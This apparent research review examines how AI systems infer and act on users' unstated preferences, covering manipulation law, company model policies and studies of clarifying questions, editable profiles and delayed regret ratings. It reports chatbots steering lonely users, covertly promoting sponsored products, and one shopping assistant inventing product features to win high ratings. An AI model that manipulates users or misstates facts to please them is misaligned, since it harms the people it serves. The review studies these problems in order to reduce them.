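Suppose the user's wish for human company would stay at 60 out of 100 without the chatbot, but falls to 58, 56, 54 and 52 over four weeks with it. The gaps are 2, 4, 6 and 8, which add up to 20. If B is 15, the chatbot breaks the first limit in the fourth week.

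Kanwal and Tran intend the second limit to control the speed of change. But as written, it caps the size of the gap, so it allows a sudden jump that stays under the cap. The formula also compares average expected preferences, so a chatbot equally likely to make the user more sociable or more withdrawn could show no gap.

The choice of baseline matters too. If the user would have become steadily more isolated without the chatbot, staying close to that path would be a poor result. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing preferences reflect harm, such as addiction. For teaching software, they suggest using a human tutor as the baseline.

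The second constraint has the same weakness as relying on the person's final judgement, which the chatbot may have shaped. A user who has come to prefer the chatbot to people may fully endorse the past year. The other constraints might prevent this, but only if designers can measure the changes and choose sensible limits. Kanwal and Tran leave the measures, the limits and the baseline open, and describe the five constraints as one possible set. They haven't tested the approach on real users. Their approach avoids ParetoUD's inaction by letting designers choose values for B and δ, and those values contain the normative assumption.

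Their model does make it easier to see who is responsible for an influence, because it separates what the AI does from how the company designs the interaction. A chatbot may have learned in training to ask one more question, or a designer may have added an "Are you sure you want to leave?" screen, which retraining the chatbot would not remove.

### What European law prohibits

Article 5 of the EU AI Act contains two bans that are relevant to the lonely user. The first covers AI systems that use "subliminal techniques beyond a person's consciousness" or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". It applies only if the system also appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The second covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability, or specific social or economic situation.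 Both bans require that the system materially distort behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

The EU AI Act covers systems whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so a company can break the law without meaning to. The word "purposefully" makes this less clear for manipulative techniques. *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, which discussed the draft law, proposed reading the word to mean a systematic pattern rather than an accident, without requiring the system to reason like a human. The European Commission's non-binding guidelines of February 2025 take a similar approach and include systems that learn manipulative techniques from their training data or user feedback, even if nobody intended it.

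The choir suggestion is clearly legal. Selling a single cheap subscription probably causes too little harm to break the ban, even if the chatbot timed the offer to exploit a weak moment. But harm can be psychological as well as financial, and it can build up over time, so a chatbot that gradually cut someone off from other people might cause enough harm to break it. Loneliness isn't one of the listed vulnerabilities, so a lonely 35-year-old would probably have to rely on the first ban, though an isolated 85-year-old might be covered because of their age.

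The harm threshold also permits some hidden influence. One example in the guidelines is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The temporary discomfort of stopping doesn't count as significant harm, because the long-term benefits outweigh it. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's concern about autonomy would still apply. Under the Act, common and legitimate commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with the law, are also not in themselves harmful manipulation.

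The bans took effect in February 2025. Since that August, national authorities have been able to fine a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Breaches may be hard to prove. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* cites the legal scholar Lauren Willis, who notes that courts usually ask how a reasonable person would react to an advert. That question makes little sense if software wrote the advert for one person at one moment. The company may not even be able to recover what each user saw.

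### Profiling and neural data

European data-protection law applies earlier, when the chatbot makes the inference. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, which would include estimating how lonely they are. A company needs a legal basis for this, such as consent, and must tell people what it does with their data. Anyone can object to profiling for direct marketing, and the company must then stop. The user could block the targeted subscription offer without proving harm, but only if they knew about the profiling.

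The GDPR sets stricter rules for data about health. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that these rules can cover data that reveals a sensitive fact only indirectly. A note that the user seems depressed would probably qualify, but it is less clear whether a note that they seem lonely would. The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects, but choosing when to show a cheap offer is unlikely to count.

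In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined the company behind the companion chatbot Replika €5 million under the GDPR, partly because the company lacked a valid legal basis for using people's data and had no adequate age checks. The case did not depend on whether Replika had manipulated anyone.

Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity, and in 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's recordings. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the sensitive information covered by their privacy laws. California's definition covers measurements of the nervous system but excludes information "inferred from nonneural information". It would therefore cover the EEG recordings in the experiments on chatbots and images, but not a conclusion about loneliness drawn from someone's messages, however intimate or accurate.

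### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

AI companies also write their own rules, which can cover behaviour that is legal. OpenAI's Model Spec, revised on 29 October 2026, allows models to infer what users want. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that a new subsection, "consider context carefully", explains how models should use conversations and memories to understand people's intentions and preferences. Under the Spec, models should also strengthen people's ability to make their own choices. An earlier version already included an instruction to avoid "steering users with an agenda", in OpenAI's words, which would rule out prolonging a chat to increase use of the product.

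OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company doesn't want models to decide for themselves what benefits humanity. Models instead follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. If OpenAI trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". By this reasoning, a chatbot shouldn't refuse to talk to the lonely user just because it concludes that they need friends.

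OpenAI has also tried to limit emotional reliance. In October 2025 it added a section to the Spec called "Respect real-world ties", which discouraged responses that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the chatbot. The same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) introduced a test for emotional reliance. The company reported that an update to ChatGPT had reduced undesirable responses in conversations about mental and emotional distress by 65–80%.

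Anthropic's constitution for Claude puts more emphasis on long-term interests. Askell and Carlsmith want people to return to Claude as they would to a "trusted person who cares about our wellbeing", rather than out of compulsion. Claude can emotionally support someone who relies on it, while showing that it cares whether they have other sources of support. The constitution also suggests a version of the hidden-influence test. If Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is influencing them, something has probably gone wrong. Businesses that build products with Claude can't instruct it to manipulate users against their interests, for example by creating false urgency or exploiting their emotions. This would rule out the one-in-the-morning sales pitch, even where the harm is too small for the AI Act to apply.

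The two documents would probably lead to similar behaviour in most conversations with the lonely user. They might differ if the user asked for company every night and didn't want to hear about choirs. OpenAI treats instructions as usually the clearest sign of what people value, so the request would carry a lot of weight. Under the constitution, Claude would also consider whether the user would, on reflection, endorse relying on it, which it can only guess.

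Neither document guarantees how a model will behave. *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from the German news site KIberblick, quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

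A company may still use the inference in many ways. Its chatbot may detect that a user is lonely, store that information where data-protection law allows, offer comfort and suggest spending time with others. The company may sell companion subscriptions and advertise them to lonely people who haven't objected to the profiling. It may even train a model to keep people talking, because the AI Act doesn't ban rewarding engagement unless the resulting system manipulates people or exploits a listed vulnerability in ways likely to cause significant harm.

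## How can a system serve unstated preferences without steering the user?

An AI agent booking a flight from Melbourne to Washington may guess that the traveller would hate a long layover. It can act on the guess, ask about it, or store it where the traveller can correct it. Its designers can also check later whether the traveller was happy with the flight, and limit the company's other uses of the guess. The evidence for these measures ranges from experiments with hundreds of people to a mathematical model that nobody has tested on real users.

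### When to ask and when to act

A question is useful only if the answer could change what the agent does. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, define its value as:

value of asking = expected result of asking first − expected result of acting now

The agent should ask about a preference when the expected benefit of knowing it outweighs the inconvenience of interrupting the user. Suppose the cheapest flight has a long layover, and a flight with a short one costs $150 more. A traveller who minds the long layover would pay $450 to avoid it, so the cheapest ticket leaves them $300 worse off. A traveller who doesn't mind loses $150 if the agent buys the quicker flight. The agent estimates a 70% chance that this traveller minds.

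| | Loss if the traveller minds (70%) | Loss if they don't (30%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the cheap ticket | $300 | $0 | $210 |
| Buy the quicker ticket | $0 | $150 | $45 |

If the agent has to act now, it should buy the quicker ticket, at an average loss of $45. A reliable answer would remove that loss, so the question is worth $45. If an interruption costs the traveller the equivalent of $5, the agent should ask. If the agent were 98% sure that the traveller minded, the average loss would be only $3, and it should buy the quicker ticket without asking. The same is true if the traveller can swap either ticket for $10, as long as they check the booking in time.

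*Act or Clarify?* (Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues, 2026) examined when people ask a clarifying question before acting. In the study, 125 people imagined situations such as tending a bar when a customer asks what drinks there are. If the list was short, they often read out the whole list. If it was long and the customer's taste was unclear, they were more likely to ask what kind of drink the customer wanted. In a second experiment, people were also slightly more likely to ask when a mistake would be serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer.

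AI models seem to be worse at this. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) told six models how much each question would cost, from 1 to 10. Asking was worthwhile up to a cost of about 5.3, but none of the models adjusted to the cost. Three asked almost every time, and another asked only 19–29% of the time even when the cost was low.

More capable models also ask too often. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 4,320 problems, such as choosing an apartment for a group. If the same apartment is best whatever the group's missing preference is, the model should choose it without asking. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra picked the right kind of response 93% of the time, but it made 303 of its 321 errors on problems where it already had enough information to act. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet made 468 of its 551 errors on such problems. Clearer instructions about the form of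 the answer greatly reduced these errors in a related test, so the original wording may have caused some of them.

### Teaching language models to ask

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 questioned people for up to five minutes about which articles they liked, when stealing bread is acceptable, or which email addresses a website should allow. Other participants wrote a description of their preferences instead. GPT-4 then predicted each person's answers to new cases. Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three subjects, although the difference on stealing bread could be due to chance. People also generally found answering questions less demanding than writing a description.

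The descriptions were sometimes wrong as well as incomplete. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu".

Later researchers trained models to ask users about their preferences, rather than only instructing them to. The model in *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) first asks about broad film preferences, such as genre and decade, then about directors, tone and special effects. This order could reduce the number of questions, since the model doesn't need to ask about special effects in horror films once a user has ruled out horror.

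M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on detailed descriptions of photographs. Software removed up to 15 details from each description and turned the rest into a request for an image. The model questioned a simulated user who knew the full description, and earned a reward for each missing detail it recovered. After training, it recovered 78% of the missing details, compared with 28% before. When it couldn't ask questions, it recovered about 14% both before and after training, so the improvement came from asking better questions.

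The researchers then tested the model on 76 people, who each tried to recreate six photographs and could stop answering whenever they liked. With the trained version, people answered an average of 2.8 questions per image instead of 4.9, and the results matched the photographs more closely. The questions and answers were longer, so people read and wrote more in total (267 words instead of 195), but they finished about a minute and a half sooner.

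The best available answer to the complaint that constant questions are annoying is that a system can ask fewer if it chooses them well, although M R and colleagues didn't measure annoyance. Their participants could also look at the photograph throughout, so the questions only had to draw out details they could see. Someone who wants "a nice picture for the hall" may have no such details in mind.

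### Can asking create a preference?

A traveller with no view on layovers might agree if the agent says, "You prefer short layovers, don't you?" Participants in the choice blindness experiments defended choices they had never made, and some later came to like the option they had been told they chose.

Li, Tamkin and colleagues tested whether GPT-4's questions changed people's opinions by comparing people who had answered them with people who had only written descriptions. Similar shares of both groups said yes to each test case, so the questions did not noticeably shift opinion overall. But the comparison would miss changes that cancelled out, such as some people becoming stricter about stealing and others more lenient. GPT-4 was also asking people what they thought, and an agent that states its guess may have more influence. A cautious designer could have the agent present both tickets neutrally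 before revealing which one it expects the traveller to prefer.

People may also answer wrongly because they don't know what they want. Suppose the traveller's answer has only a 90% chance of matching what they will be happy with. Following it would then lose $25.50 on average, so the question is worth $19.50 instead of $45. If the chance is below about 82%, the question is worth nothing, because the agent should buy the quicker ticket whatever the traveller says.

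Whether to trust what people say about their preferences depends on the subject. Morris and colleagues found that people could usually report how much named attributes, such as the size of a home, affected their choices. They can probably do the same for layovers when choosing flights. People are less likely to know that they favour longer chatbot answers, so a designer could show them a long and a short version in random order and see which they find more useful.

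### Letting users correct what a system has inferred

Editing a profile takes less effort than answering questions when most of the system's guesses are right, because the user only has to correct the wrong ones. Someone who asked ChatGPT for bands like Nirvana on a friend's behalf could delete the note that they like Nirvana. The note would be easier to judge if it also included the evidence, such as "asked once for similar bands".

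Users also need to know when a note affects an answer. *Consumer Manipulation via Online Behavioral Advertising* (2024) points out that even people who know that advertisers track their scrolling can't always tell which advert resulted from which pause. A profile page leaves users with the same problem unless the chatbot also shows which notes it used for each answer.

Attribution Shield, a tool Dash and colleagues built for their study of ChatGPT's memory, predicts what ChatGPT would record from a message before any note exists. If the prediction contains sensitive information, the tool warns the user and suggests a less personal wording. For example, "I really need to quit smoking cannabis" becomes "What are some strategies for quitting cannabis?" The predictions come from open models, which the researchers gave examples of real messages and the notes ChatGPT had made from them.

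The researchers tested the rewording on about 36 messages. GPT-4o judged that 94% or 100% of the new versions revealed less about the user, depending on how they had prepared the model. Two of the researchers checked the same messages and got similar results. They also judged that 87–91% of the rewordings still led to a useful answer.

That test was small and had no outside judges, and nobody used the tool in everyday conversation. A chatbot might also guess that someone who asks how to quit cannabis uses it, even if the question is worded impersonally. Because the tool withholds information instead of correcting it, a user who wants advice suited to their own situation may have to reveal the details anyway.

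### Retraining an algorithm against one's own impulses

Many recommender systems have no profile that users can edit, so users have to correct them through their behaviour. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) models how hard this is, building on Kleinberg and colleagues' idea of two selves.

In one of Shirali's examples, someone wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. Their considered judgment determines whether they play what the app recommends, and their impulses determine how long they listen. The app is designed for long sessions, so it favors the singer. To get calm music, the user has to turn down the singer's songs often enough that recommending them becomes a poor way to get long sessions. Each time they refuse, they give up some enjoyment now in return for better recommendations later.

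If calm music is worth *b* to the considered self and the singer's songs are worth *a*, refusing pays off only for users who look far enough ahead:

recommendations ahead > b / (b − a)

If *b* is 5 and *a* is 4, the user has to consider more than five future recommendations. If *a* is 4.5, the threshold rises to ten. Retraining the app is therefore hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good, although the user then loses less each time by giving in. Users who don't look far enough ahead play whatever the app recommends, and the app learns to keep recommending the singer. The threshold applies when there is a strong enough reason for the app to recommend the singer by default, for example because many other users really do want those songs.

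A small extra signal can help. Suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and pressing it costs the user a little effort, *c*. The user can then make their wishes clear without refusing every song by the singer. If *s* is the time they spend on calm music divided by the time they spend on the singer, the requirement becomes:

recommendations ahead > (b − (a × s − c)) / (b − a)

If the user listens to the singer for twice as long (*s* = 0.5) and a click costs 0.5, the requirement falls from 5 to 3.5. If they listen for five times as long, it falls only to 4.7, so the button helps less when the content is harder to stop playing.

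Shirali assumes that users know what each option is worth to them and that the app knows how different kinds of users behave. Real users may not know how the app works or how to influence it, and few press the "show less" buttons that platforms provide. The model therefore supports the claim that retraining an algorithm can be a burden more strongly than the claim that a button would remove that burden. Shirali also notes that a platform could reduce the burden by optimizing for something other than engagement.

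### Asking about regret later

When someone returns to a system, its designer can infer that they expect the next session to be worthwhile, but not how they feel about the previous one. The designer can ask them that directly, once they have had time to see the results of that session.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested delayed ratings on a shopping assistant. The researchers trained one version on ratings given straight after the conversation, and another on ratings given after a language model had simulated what would happen if the customer followed the advice. Another AI model stood in for the customers. The version trained on immediate ratings sometimes invented features. For example, it told a customer who needed an 8K television that a lower-resolution one was suitable.

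In a study with 200 people, the two versions got almost the same ratings at first, 3.74 and 3.69 out of 5. Participants who had bought something then learned whether it met their requirements. After that, the average rating for the version trained on immediate ratings fell to 2.65, while the other's was 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers chose to return the item, was 64% for the version trained on immediate ratings and 23% for the other.

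Television resolution is easy to check, and the researchers told participants what to look for. But no single fact can show whether an evening of videos was worthwhile, so researchers ask people to judge. *What Social Media Use Do People Regret?* (2024) had them rate the statement "I feel regret about this phone use session" on a seven-point scale. It cautions that regret involves comparing alternatives, so people may need time to reflect before they can answer reliably. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) asked people each evening for a week whether they felt regret, whether they had spent more time on their phones than they intended, and whether the time had been meaningful. Someone can spend longer than planned and be glad of it, so the three answers together are more useful than any one of them.

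Few users will answer such surveys regularly. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) calls the answers to its satisfaction questionnaire "extremely sparse". A company could still survey a random sample of users to compare two versions of a product. It shouldn't wait for complaints, because, as Sharma and colleagues point out, someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice may never go back to say so. A survey would still miss people who haven't realised they were misled.

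### Keeping inferred weaknesses out of sales and retention

A company could let its chatbot use signs of loneliness to suggest joining a choir, but not to time a subscription offer or to discourage the user from logging off. This rule would protect users who don't notice the influence or can't resist it.

The evidence on how to avoid steering users is indirect. In the bookshop experiment by Salvi and colleagues, removing the chatbot's instructions to promote sponsored books reduced its influence much more than adding a warning and labels did.

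The warning may have left out information people wanted. After the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored books, the share of people who kept their book instead of taking a dollar fell by about five percentage points in all the groups with a persuasive chatbot. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the warning and labels.

Deleting the note about a user's loneliness would not be enough to prevent steering, because a system still optimised for sales or retention can find other cues, as Williams and colleagues' chatbot did with users' favourite colours. An auditor could instead test the system's behaviour by creating accounts that differ only in signs of loneliness and checking whether they receive different offers.

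Disclosure can help if it reveals the right information. Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required companies to make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) tested this kind of notice on 1,500 British adults, who discussed a policy with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without a notice and by 13.1 with an "AI-generated" label. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to an AI system, so they learned little from the label.

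A third group also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. Their support rose by only 6.3 points. Seeing the instructions halved the effect, but this protection may weaken once people get used to such notices. The shopping warning said only that the chatbot would promote some products, which may be why it protected people less. People choosing between unfamiliar books may also have had fewer counterarguments than people discussing politics.

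A general notice is even less informative when a system adapts to the individual. Wei and colleagues note that people who are told a chatbot senses their bodily reactions may still not know when or how it changed a particular reply. Companies also have a reason to disclose as little as possible, since people who saw a campaign chatbot's instructions thought worse of the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr argue that disclosures of a chatbot's purpose should be binding and open to audit, because a company could otherwise misstate that purpose.
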